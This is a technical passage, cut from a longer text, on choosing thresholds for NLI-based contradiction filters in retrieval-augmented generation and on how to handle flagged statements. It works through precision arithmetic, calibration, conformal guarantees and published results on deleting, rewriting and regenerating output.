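Most statements in a typical explanation are good, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose that the source contradicts 50 of 1,000 sentences, that the filter has a recall of 90%, and that it wrongly flags 9.6% of the good sentences. It then flags 45 real contradictions and 91 good sentences, and its precision is 45 / 136 = 33%. In general, with recall r and false alarm rate f:

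precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The same filter looks much better or worse depending on how often the language model contradicts its sources:

| Contradicted sentences per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| 50 | 45 | 91 | 33% |
| 200 | 180 | 77 | 70% |

Replacing the language model with a more faithful one lowers the filter's precision, even if the filter stays the same, because fewer of the generated sentences are contradictions. At 50 contradictions per 1,000 sentences and the same recall, a precision of 80% requires a false alarm rate of about 1.2% per sentence. This problem doesn't show up on benchmarks in which half the examples are contradictions.

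### Weighing the two kinds of error

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that the source contradicts a statement, C_m the cost of missing a contradiction and C_g the cost of losing a good statement. Keeping the statement has an expected cost of p × C_m, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_g. Removal is cheaper when:

p > C_g / (C_g + C_m)

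If missing a contradiction is as harmful as removing a good sentence, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as harmful, as it might be in medical advice, the threshold falls to 0.1. If removing a good sentence is twice as harmful as missing a contradiction, the threshold rises to 0.67. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove the same rule in another form, in which a system should affirm a scientific claim only if the odds in its favour exceed the harm of false support divided by the harm of false refutation.

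When the scores are not calibrated, a developer can measure recall r(t) and the false alarm rate f(t) at each threshold t on labelled data, then choose the t that minimises:

C_m × π × [1 − r(t)] + C_g × (1 − π) × f(t)

The value of π should be the share of contradictions expected in use, which may differ from the share in the labelled data.

A filter with a precision of 33% can still be worth running. In the example above, it removes 45 contradictions along with 91 good sentences, so it is better than no filter if a missed contradiction is more than about twice as harmful as a lost good sentence. A different threshold might do better. Deleting a wrongly flagged sentence also does more harm than checking it a second time.

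### Fixed cautious values

Many systems use a fixed threshold. Dixit and Pandey require a score of 0.60 for either entailment or contradiction, with a margin of 0.10, which is presumably how far one score must exceed the other. Abdaljalil and colleagues use the same pair of thresholds for every dataset and language model, chosen to favour precision over recall. They argue that tuning for each benchmark risks overfitting and makes it harder to isolate the effect of abstention.

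A fixed threshold needs no labelled data, but it doesn't indicate the false alarm rate. On SciFact, Abdaljalil and colleagues' system was correct about 40% of the time with each of six language models. All the test claims apparently carried the label for insufficient evidence, so the supposedly conservative thresholds must have produced a definite verdict on about 60% of them. The labels may be wrong, because the paper describes using SciFact's annotated evidence sentences, which claims with insufficient evidence normally lack. In either case, the result doesn't support calling the thresholds conservative.

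A developer can check a fixed threshold with little effort by running the filter on statements known not to contradict their passages. If the filter flags none of 300 such statements, the developer can be about 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, provided the statements are independent and typical of those in use.

### Tuning on labelled data and HALT-RAG

Measuring recall takes more work. If the source contradicts one sentence in twenty, someone must label about 1,000 sentences to find 50 contradictions. The sample also needs the same mix of cases as real use, unlike the tuning data behind the 0.52 cut-off in the SciFact and CliniFact study, which had no neutral cases.

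In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) tuned thresholds by looking for the one with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70. Their system cuts the source and the generated text into windows of 320 tokens and runs two NLI models on pairs of windows. It combines the highest and average NLI probabilities with simple measurements of the text, such as its length and its word overlap with the source. A small classifier turns these into one probability that the output contains anything contradicted or unsupported, so HALT-RAG checks for support, not only for contradiction.

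Goswami and Kurra took their test data from *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark for recognising unsupported or false output. They split it into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The last two columns below are calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy, which together show that half of the test outputs were unsupported or false.

| Task | Threshold | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision if 5% of outputs were bad |
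|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.377 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 34% | 12% |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.6% | 76% |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 32% | 11% |

The question-answering result is excellent. On summaries and dialogue, however, the classifier flagged about a third of the good outputs, and the precision floor of 0.70 does little to limit such errors when bad outputs are rarer than in the benchmark. For a precision floor to hold in use, a developer must compute precision using the share of bad outputs expected there.

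All three thresholds are below 0.5, which is normal when maximising F1. F1 equals twice the number of true flags, divided by the sum of all flags and all bad outputs. Flagging one more output with probability p of being bad adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For summaries, the best F1 was 0.78, so the threshold should be near 0.39. For dialogue, half of F1 is 0.37, and the higher threshold of 0.421 probably reflects the precision floor.

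Using a threshold of 0.377 amounts to treating a missed bad output as about 1.7 times as harmful as a false flag. That ratio is a by-product of maximising F1 and doesn't reflect how much harm each error would cause. If the developer can estimate those harms, even roughly, it is better to choose the threshold that minimises expected harm.

### Calibration

Calibration turns a raw score into a probability using labelled examples. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the score s by learning two numbers, a and b:

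p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × s + b))]

Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps, which can follow more shapes than Platt scaling but needs more data. Goswami and Kurra used Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for the other two tasks. They report expected calibration errors between 0.005 and 0.013. This error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of bad outputs across groups of predictions with similar probabilities. As they describe the procedure, they fitted the calibration to the same predictions they used for the results, so errors on new data would probably be larger.

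The 0.377 threshold applies to probabilities calibrated on data in which half the outputs are bad. If only 5% were bad, correcting the odds for that rate would lower a probability of 0.377 to about 3%, so reusing the threshold would flag outputs that are almost certainly fine.

Dixit and Pandey trained a calibrator on 10,000 examples from VitaminC. It uses the NLI-based score and other signals, including how many of the language model's sampled verdicts agree. On FEVER, removing the calibrator lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 77.5% and raised the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), from 0.083 to 0.161. On VitaminC, the Brier score rose only from 0.073 to 0.085.

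Calibration helped much less with evidence about the wrong subject. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of their system's errors. Retrieval failures, mostly pages about the wrong entity, were the largest group and had the highest confidence. If a sentence about the Birch Bridge and a real contradiction both score 0.9, calibration based only on the score gives them the same probability. Dixit and Pandey's calibrator used other signals too, but apparently none that reliably identified the wrong page.

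### Abstaining on uncertain scores

The filter can also have two thresholds and abstain between them, which means sending the statement to a person or a slower checker. If this review costs C_r and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest choice when:

C_r / C_m < p < 1 − C_r / C_g

With costs of 9 for a missed contradiction, 1 for a lost good statement and 0.3 for a review, the filter should keep statements with a contradiction probability below 0.03, remove those above 0.70 and send the rest for review. If a review costs more than 0.9, a single threshold for keeping or removing statements is best.

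Goswami and Kurra had HALT-RAG abstain on the roughly 10% of outputs with the least certain verdicts. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on summaries, from 0.71 to 0.78 on dialogue and from 0.984 to 0.998 on question answering. The published F1 scores imply that recall on summaries fell from 0.85 to about 0.77, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer outputs.

Abstaining on low-confidence verdicts lowers the error rate only if those verdicts are wrong more often than the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if average accuracy never falls as confidence rises, raising the confidence threshold can't increase the error rate among the remaining verdicts. For each critical part of a claim, they take the absolute difference between the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score. The largest of these differences is the confidence score for the claim. On SciFact, abstaining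 on the least confident fifth of claims lowered the error rate from about 60% to 50%.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the same step slightly raised the error rate for all six language models. With GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. The paper concludes that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage (the share of cases that receive a verdict), but its PubMedQA figures don't support this when the system abstains on only a fifth of the cases.

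Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between entailment and contradiction is close to zero both when strong evidence conflicts and when there is no evidence. A contradiction filter that abstained on small gaps would therefore send every unsupported addition to a reviewer. Basing the abstention band on the contradiction probability alone avoids this.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answer. The system splits the answer into claims, scores its confidence in each one and deletes those that score below a threshold λ. The aim is to set λ so that the remaining claims are all correct with probability at least 1 − α.

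The developer first labels the claims in n earlier answers. For each answer i, V_i is the highest score of any wrong claim, so a threshold at V_i removes all the wrong claims if the system keeps only scores above it. An answer without wrong claims gets V_i = −∞. The developer then sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k. In the form given by Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*:

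k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, λ = V₍ₖ₎

The brackets mean rounding up. With 30 labelled answers, a 90% target gives k = 28. A 95% target gives k = 30, so the worst answer sets the threshold. If k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the system deletes everything.

The proof's main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new answer is no different in kind from the labelled ones. The new answer's value of V is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, the chance that it is no higher than the value in position k is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the scores, but with random scores the system would have to delete far more correct claims to meet it.

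A contradiction filter can use 1 minus the contradiction score as its confidence and count a statement as wrong only if the source contradicts it. Its target is then easier to meet than a support check's. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being contradicted by the source, about 60% of ten-sentence explanations contain no contradiction, so a target of about 60% would need no filtering.

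The 95% guarantee is an average over many answers and many possible sets of labelled examples, so it may not hold for explanations on a particular subject or with a particular calibration set. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, with 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good statements the filter removes, and an empty answer counts as correct.

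Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 without retrieved passages and scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. On biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

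Later tests with retrieval lost much more of the text. Rehman and Yeh tested two models on 60 questions from each of three datasets, repeatedly using half of the questions for calibration. With a 95% target, they found:

| Model | Dataset | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
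| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Without filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions were fully supported. The filter raised this to 89% among the answers that still had any content, but it removed everything from five answers in six. This happened partly because the calibration set was so small that one unusual answer determined the 95% threshold. The scores probably also contributed, since they measure only similarity between the query, the passage and the claim.

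*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives clearer evidence that scores can be poor at separating supported claims from unsupported ones. When the target for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA rose from 90% to 95%, the share of answers with any claims left fell from 61% to 21%, and the share of remaining claims that were supported fell from 91% to 87%. The highest-scoring claims were therefore no more reliable than those just below them, and the system approached its target mainly by leaving fewer claims that could be wrong.

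*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes NLI models among its scorers. On biographies, an NLI model that compared each claim with the whole reference text did as well as or better than language models asked for a confidence score. But all the scorers kept few correct claims when the factuality target was high.

A threshold can miss its target when the calibration data doesn't match the data in use. In tests, when a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims was applied to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Replacing some correct claims with plausible false ones in the test data alone had the same effect. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. The developer needs to recalibrate after changing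 the language model or the method of splitting text, and probably after changing the retriever.

### Opposite results on HaluEval

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used conformal calibration to guarantee recall over whole answers. The method sorts the scores of n answers known to be bad and sets the threshold at position ⌈(n + 1)α⌉ from the bottom, so that about 95% of new bad answers should score at or above it when α is 0.05. (A strict guarantee requires rounding down, but with about 600 examples the difference is tiny.)

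The score averages three measures: the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document, the share of words in the answer that have no similar word in the source, and an NLI measure. For each sentence in the answer, the NLI measure takes the highest entailment probability across the documents. It then subtracts the lowest of these values from 1, so it measures lack of entailment and does not use the contradiction probability.

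| Dataset | Origin of the bad answers | Bad answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% |

The method worked perfectly on swapped answers, which usually have little to do with the document. On HaluEval, it flagged every faithful answer, as did the NLI measure alone. A random score would have flagged about 95% of both groups, so the HaluEval result is slightly worse than chance and the RAGTruth result is only slightly better. The WikiBio figure is based on very few faithful texts, since 92% of the 238 texts were bad.

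Sinha also tested a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, on HaluEval. It flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, but it caught 67% of the bad ones, while the other methods were required to catch 95%. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% would still flag about 78% of faithful answers, so the judge was clearly better at that level. The experiment doesn't show how many faithful answers the judge would flag if it had to catch 95% of the bad ones.

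These results seem to contradict HALT-RAG's, which caught 97% of bad answers in HaluEval's question-answering data with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. The main difference is probably that HALT-RAG trained a classifier on HaluEval's own labels, so it could learn any pattern in its features that separated good answers from bad ones, including differences in length. Sinha used labels only to set a threshold on a score with fixed weights.

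Length is a strong clue to which answers are bad in this benchmark. HaluEval's bad answers come from ChatGPT, which was instructed to write them, and only difficult ones were kept. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that bad answers tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in its main datasets, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex detectors. Length could also explain why Sinha's score did worse than chance, since a long false answer that repeats much of the source can look closer to it than a correct answer of a few words.

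This explanation fits the evidence but is unproven. Removing the length and overlap features from HALT-RAG lowered F1 by only 1.3 percentage points, though Goswami and Kurra ran that test on summaries. They attribute the high question-answering score to short, self-contained answers. Sinha imitated HALT-RAG with a calibrated pair of NLI models, which flagged 57% of faithful HaluEval answers while catching 93% of the bad ones. That 57% was much lower than the rate for the other similarity and NLI methods but far above 1.6%. The different recall targets explain little of the gap in question answering, because HALT-RAG's recall there was higher than Sinha's target.

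RAGTruth is the more informative of Sinha's tests for a contradiction filter because its errors arose in ordinary answers from several language models. But Sinha's method treats a whole answer as suspect if any sentence lacks support, so an unsupported addition can raise the score as much as a contradiction. The 88% is therefore a reason for caution about support checks that demand very high recall, but it doesn't estimate the false alarm rate of a filter that checks each statement separately for contradictions.

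## Removing, rewriting or regenerating flagged statements

The threshold determines which statements are flagged, but flagging alone doesn't change what the user sees. The system can then choose a different draft, delete or rewrite the flagged statement, regenerate the whole explanation, or withhold the explanation. The harm from a wrong flag depends on which action the system takes, and even a correct flag can lead to a worse explanation if the action is poorly carried out.

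### Choosing among several drafts

An early use of NLI on generated text involved no editing at all. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, worked with a chatbot that had a persona, a short list of facts such as "I love country music". The chatbot picked each reply from a list of candidates, and in one example its two highest-scoring candidates both expressed a dislike of country music. The researchers compared every candidate with every persona sentence and penalised those that the NLI model labelled as contradictions:

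new score = s − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × c

Here s is the candidate's original score, s₁ and sₖ are the original scores of the first and kth candidates, and c is the NLI model's highest confidence in a contradiction (0 if it found none). With λ = 1 and c = 1, the top candidate drops to position k. Welleck and colleagues set k to 10.

The penalty reduced the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona from 32.5% to 9.0% for facts about what the speaker has, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for attributes. The test lists for these results always included replies consistent with the persona. The gain was smaller in live conversations, where people marked 23% of the chatbot's replies as contradictions without the penalty and 19% with it, or 25% and 16% after a correction for how strict each person was.

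The NLI model was trained on dialogue. A model trained only on SNLI's photo captions classified 47% of the dialogue pairs correctly, compared with 90% for the same kind of model trained on dialogue.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used NLI models to rerank news summaries. They scored each summary by averaging its sentences' highest entailment probabilities, as SummaC's simpler method later did. Each of the 107 articles had five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. They also tested the models on 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, with the source sentence as the premise.

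| Ranked by | Incorrect summary in first place | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser's own order | 42.1% | not tested |
| Chance | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Stacked encoders (SSE) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | not tested | 16.1% |

Two of the five NLI models made the summaries worse than no reranking. Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. The net difference was only three summaries (14 got worse and 11 got better), so the rise could be due to chance. They did not have BERT, the best of the five models, ready for this test.

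One example shows how wrong the scores could be. The source describes a house that was built for a former Australian prime minister and opened for inspection the day after his death. All five models gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to a summary sentence stating that the house "was built for inspection". Current NLI models are much better, but a reranker still depends on the same kind of score.

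Extra drafts help only if one of them is good and the filter can find it. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to write five explanations for each of 250 answers to common-sense questions. All three human judges accepted the model's default draft in 46.3% of cases and at least one of the five in 79.5%, although the four extra drafts were individually worse (25.1% acceptable). A filter trained on human judgements to assess overall quality, not agreement with a source, picked an acceptable draft 59.9% of the time. Selecting by GPT-3's own probabilities succeeded 52.0% of the time, and a perfect filter would have reached 82.0% on the same test, so the trained filter achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over GPT-3's probabilities.

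Reranking is poorly suited to long explanations. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the source, five drafts of ten sentences each have a 99% chance of including one without contradictions, but the chance falls to 70% with 30 sentences each. Real drafts share errors, because a language model that has memorized a claim about lorries on the Alder Bridge that the source contradicts will probably repeat it in every draft.

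### Deleting the statement

Deleting a flagged statement needs no second language model, but it can introduce a false claim by changing what the remaining sentences refer to. Suppose an explanation reads, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. Lorries still use it. That is why the council inspects the deck twice a year." If the filter deletes the second sentence, the bridge's age becomes the stated reason for the inspections. If no retrieved passage mentions inspections, none contradicts the new claim, so a second run of the contradiction filter will not catch it.

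Deleting a flagged statement is more dangerous when it qualifies another statement. Suppose a generated explanation says "Adults can take two tablets a day" and then "Adults with kidney disease should take only one". If the retrieved passage gives only the general dose, an NLI model may well label the exception a contradiction. Deleting the exception leaves advice that agrees with the passage but could harm readers with kidney disease. Exceptions are probably more likely than most sentences to be wrongly labeled contradictions, because they differ from the general rule in the source.

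A system can reduce both problems with a crude test for whether sentences depend on each other. If the sentence after a flagged one begins with "therefore", "this" or "that is why", deleting the flagged sentence means deleting or rewriting the next one too. If a flagged sentence contains "unless", "except" or "only", it is better to have a person review it.

The system also needs a record of which words each claim came from. Without one, it may have to delete the whole sentence, including any correct claims in it.

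### Rewriting from the evidence

Rewriting can keep the topic and replace only the error. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *RARR*, built one of the better-known systems for this and measured it in two ways. Attribution is the share of sentences that annotators judge fully supported by the evidence. Preservation is how much of the original survives:

preservation = I × max(0, 1 − L / n)

I is 1 if annotators judge that the rewrite fully keeps the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. L is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, and n is the length of the original. Correcting the year in "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932." to 1931 changes one character in 32, so preservation is 0.97. Attribution and preservation are both needed because an editor that replaced the explanation with a source passage would have perfect attribution.

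RARR used PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, for most of its steps. PaLM wrote questions that covered the text, a search engine found evidence for each, and PaLM then decided whether the text and the evidence implied the same answer. Only when they disagreed did it edit the text. The system threw out edits that changed more than 50 characters or half of the text. Gao and colleagues compared it with EFEC, an older editor trained on single sentences from Wikipedia:

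| Text | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8% |
| | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% |
| Dialogue replies | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 23.7% |
| | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% |

EFEC scored highest on attribution in every comparison, largely because it condensed passages into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, which left less to support. Current language models would do better on both attribution and preservation of the original text, but an attribution score reported alone is still just as easy to inflate by removing content.

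Without the disagreement test, which acts as a contradiction filter in front of the editor, PaLM edited the text after every piece of evidence, and the rewrite's similarity to the original fell by six to eight percentage points. In one case, the text said ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The evidence mentioned ballast water as a common route for invasive marine species. PaLM changed the text to ballast water, although the evidence didn't mention that starfish.

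Even with the test, irrelevant evidence caused bad edits. PaLM replaced a television series' correct original channel, NBC, with MeTV because a page advertised the series on MeTV, which shows repeats. Wrongly detecting a contradiction is therefore worse when the statement is rewritten than when it is deleted, because the reader gets a false statement in place of a true one.

Rewriting can break an argument too. RARR edited a text which stated that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. It corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that all the editors they tested slightly lowered the accuracy of yes/no answers drawn from such chains of reasoning, by up to 2.6 points. On factual questions, however, RARR raised accuracy by about five points.

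Narrow instructions help keep a model from changing correct statements while it repairs flagged ones. The repair prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), written for answers about images and other media, lists only the flagged claims. The model must correct a claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input supports after all, and remove one that it can neither verify nor replace. It may change other claims only as far as coherence requires. For a contradiction filter, the instruction to keep supported claims is the most valuable, because it lets the model retain statements that the filter flagged by mistake.

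### Deletion and rewriting compared

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compares these actions most directly. The study used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as suspect. Simple rules split these into 7,926 claims, and a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims with a probability below 0.5 went to repair.

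The estimates ranked claims well, but the cut-off flagged many claims that were supported. Of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human markings, Qwen flagged 2,584. Annotators had marked 1,035 of those as unsupported, for a precision of 0.401 at a recall of 0.858. The false alarm rate was 27%, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised precision only to 0.464. These figures don't apply to a contradiction filter because Qwen was checking for support, but they mean that three in five repairs began with a claim the annotators had not marked.

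The study then applied three kinds of repair to the same answers. The first deleted every flagged claim. The second replaced each claim with the source fragment that shared the most words with it, or deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The third asked a smaller model to rewrite the claim, and if that failed, it tried the source fragment and then deletion. The check rejected any text that added a number, date or name missing from the source. With the third method, 913 of the 3,014 flagged claims were rewritten, 459 were replaced with source text and 1,642 were deleted.

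Three language-model judges then marked each answer as bad if they found any unsupported content:

| Repair | Text kept | Bad according to Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Source text, else deletion | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting, else the other two | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, which is fairly good evidence that deletion leaves the least unsupported content. They agreed much less on the size of the improvement from deletion, which was 39 percentage points by Qwen's verdicts and only four by Gemma's. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), ranged from 0.072 to 0.481. Before any repair, the judges rated as bad between 74% and 98% of the answers that human annotators had found clean. Qwen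 also chose which claims to repair, so the larger improvement by its verdicts may partly reflect bias toward its own choices.

Individual cases are more informative than the percentages. For "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", the source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the date. Deleting the statement also removed the supported part, while rewriting it kept "She could face 15 years in prison." In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence calling its menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The study's measure of kept text counts this replacement as a success because the source fully supports it, even though it doesn't address the ambiance.

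Repair changed 83.5% of the 176 suspect answers in which annotators had found no errors. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it changed. Some of these changes may have fixed errors that the annotators missed, but Mulakkayala and colleagues had no human ratings of the repaired answers and could not tell how much damage repair had done. They also warn that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a test by deleting more.

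Rewriting should succeed at a higher rate for a contradiction filter than this study's 913 in 3,014, because a contradicted statement comes with a source sentence that gives the right fact, while an unsupported addition often has nothing to replace it. The study doesn't measure this advantage.

### Generating again

A regenerated explanation has no gaps or patched sentences, but working out how much more accurate it is takes some arithmetic.

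Let w be the share of drafts that are wrong, f the chance that a wrong draft passes the filter and g the chance that a good one passes. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is:

wf / [wf + (1 − w)g]

Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong, and the filter accepts 30% of wrong drafts and 90% of good ones. Out of every 100 drafts, it accepts 6 wrong ones and 72 good ones, so 7.7% of accepted drafts (6/78) are wrong. If the model instead gets a question wrong 90% of the time, perhaps because its training data conflict with the passage, the same filter accepts 27 wrong drafts and 9 good ones out of every 100, so 75% of accepted drafts are wrong.

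Independent retries don't change the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. On the easier question, a second attempt raises the chance of getting an accepted draft from 78% to 95%, but 7.7% of accepted drafts are wrong whichever attempt produced them. On the harder question, allowing five attempts raises that chance from 36% to 89%, but three-quarters of accepted drafts are still wrong.

Over a mixture of questions, retries make the accepted answers less accurate, because the hard questions are the ones that keep coming back. Here are the results for 80 of the easier questions and 20 of the harder ones:

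| Attempt | Accepted on this attempt | Wrong among these | Accepted so far | Wrong among all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6 | 14.7% | 69.6 | 14.7% |
| 2 | 18.3 | 24.6% | 87.9 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 6.0 | 40.9% | 93.9 | 18.3% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 57.5% | 96.5 | 19.3% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 67.7% | 97.8 | 20.0% |

If a wrong explanation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after three attempts, because most of the explanations a fourth would add are wrong. If a wrong explanation does three times as much harm, the system should stop after two.

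Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where a model can keep writing code until it passes a set of tests. They checked accepted programs against a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second, and for some of them no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three programming benchmarks. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that accepted answers were more likely to be wrong when the model had needed more attempts.

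False alarms also waste attempts. Ten good sentences have a 64% chance of at least one false flag, as worked out earlier, so a model that always wrote flawless ten-sentence explanations would still need almost three attempts on average. Checking each sentence as the model writes it avoids discarding the other nine. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenDiE, a system that writes several versions of the next sentence, keeps the most promising and continues from there. On questions whose passages contained deliberately altered facts, this raised the share of answers that matched the passage to 84.6%, from 81.0% with an ordinary search over words. GenDiE ranks sentences by its own probabilities instead of an NLI score, but the procedure would work with either.

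Regeneration improves accuracy if something changes between attempts. Asking again with the same prompt does not correct the model's error about lorries. Showing the model the flagged statement and the passage that contradicts it might reduce w, the chance that a draft is wrong, from 90% to 20% on the hard question. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong would then fall from 75% to 7.7%.

### Selection and the errors that a checker misses

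The calculation treats every wrong draft as equally likely to pass. In practice, a filter catches some kinds of error nearly always and others almost never. Suppose that out of 100 drafts, 80 are good, 15 contain errors that the filter always catches, and 5 contain errors that it never catches. Filtering reduces the share of wrong drafts from 20% to about 6% (5 of the 85 accepted), but running the same filter again removes none of the remaining 5.

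Reranking can put a draft first out of 100 because the source supports it well or because the NLI model overrates it, and having more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is overrated. This may be why ESIM helped a little with five candidate summaries but not with 100, although the two tests differed in other ways. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a related limit. As the number of samples grew, the chance that at least one was correct rose above 95%, but the usual methods of choosing one stopped improving before 100 samples.

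A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows the effect in training. They used an NLI model instead of GenDiE's own scores to choose the better sentence in each training pair. After one round, faithfulness on a dataset of long factual answers rose from 63.0 to 70.3 on the NLI checker's own scale, while the share of correct short answers found in the text fell slightly, from 43.1% to 42.3%. With GenDiE's own scores, the two figures were 68.2 and 43.6%. On the second dataset, correctness rose under both methods.

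A developer should therefore evaluate the finished system with a different checker from the one inside it, and preferably with some human labels. NLI models miss some kinds of error even when they are given the right passage.

### Withholding the explanation

When retries run out, or when a flagged statement is the main point of the explanation, the system can decline to answer. It can show the retrieved passages instead, which are nearly as useful for many questions. The abstention bands described earlier determine which uncertain statements go to a reviewer. If there is no reviewer, the remaining option is to withhold the answer.

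The data from Mulakkayala and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many clean answers would be lost by withholding flagged ones. Suppose a system withheld every answer that their detector flagged and in which Qwen then flagged at least one claim. It would withhold about 726 of the 943 bad answers in the test set (77%) and 147 of the 1,757 clean ones (8%). The detector alone would withhold 740 bad answers and 176 clean ones. Checking individual claims therefore adds little to the decision to withhold an answer and is mainly useful for locating the error. Results will probably be worse in a new application, because the detector was trained on other examples from the same benchmark and was the best of five training runs.

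### Provenance NLI, a ready-made validator

Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* packages most of these actions as settings in an open-source tool. It shortlists evidence by embedding and scores it with an NLI model in the usual way, but it works on chunks of text instead of single statements. These are the defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Source chunks compared with each generated chunk | 1 |
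| Chunk size | 5 sentences, with an overlap of 2 |
| Minimum confidence to pass | 0.3 |
| Maximum length of the model's input | 256 tokens |
| Action on failure | `noop` |

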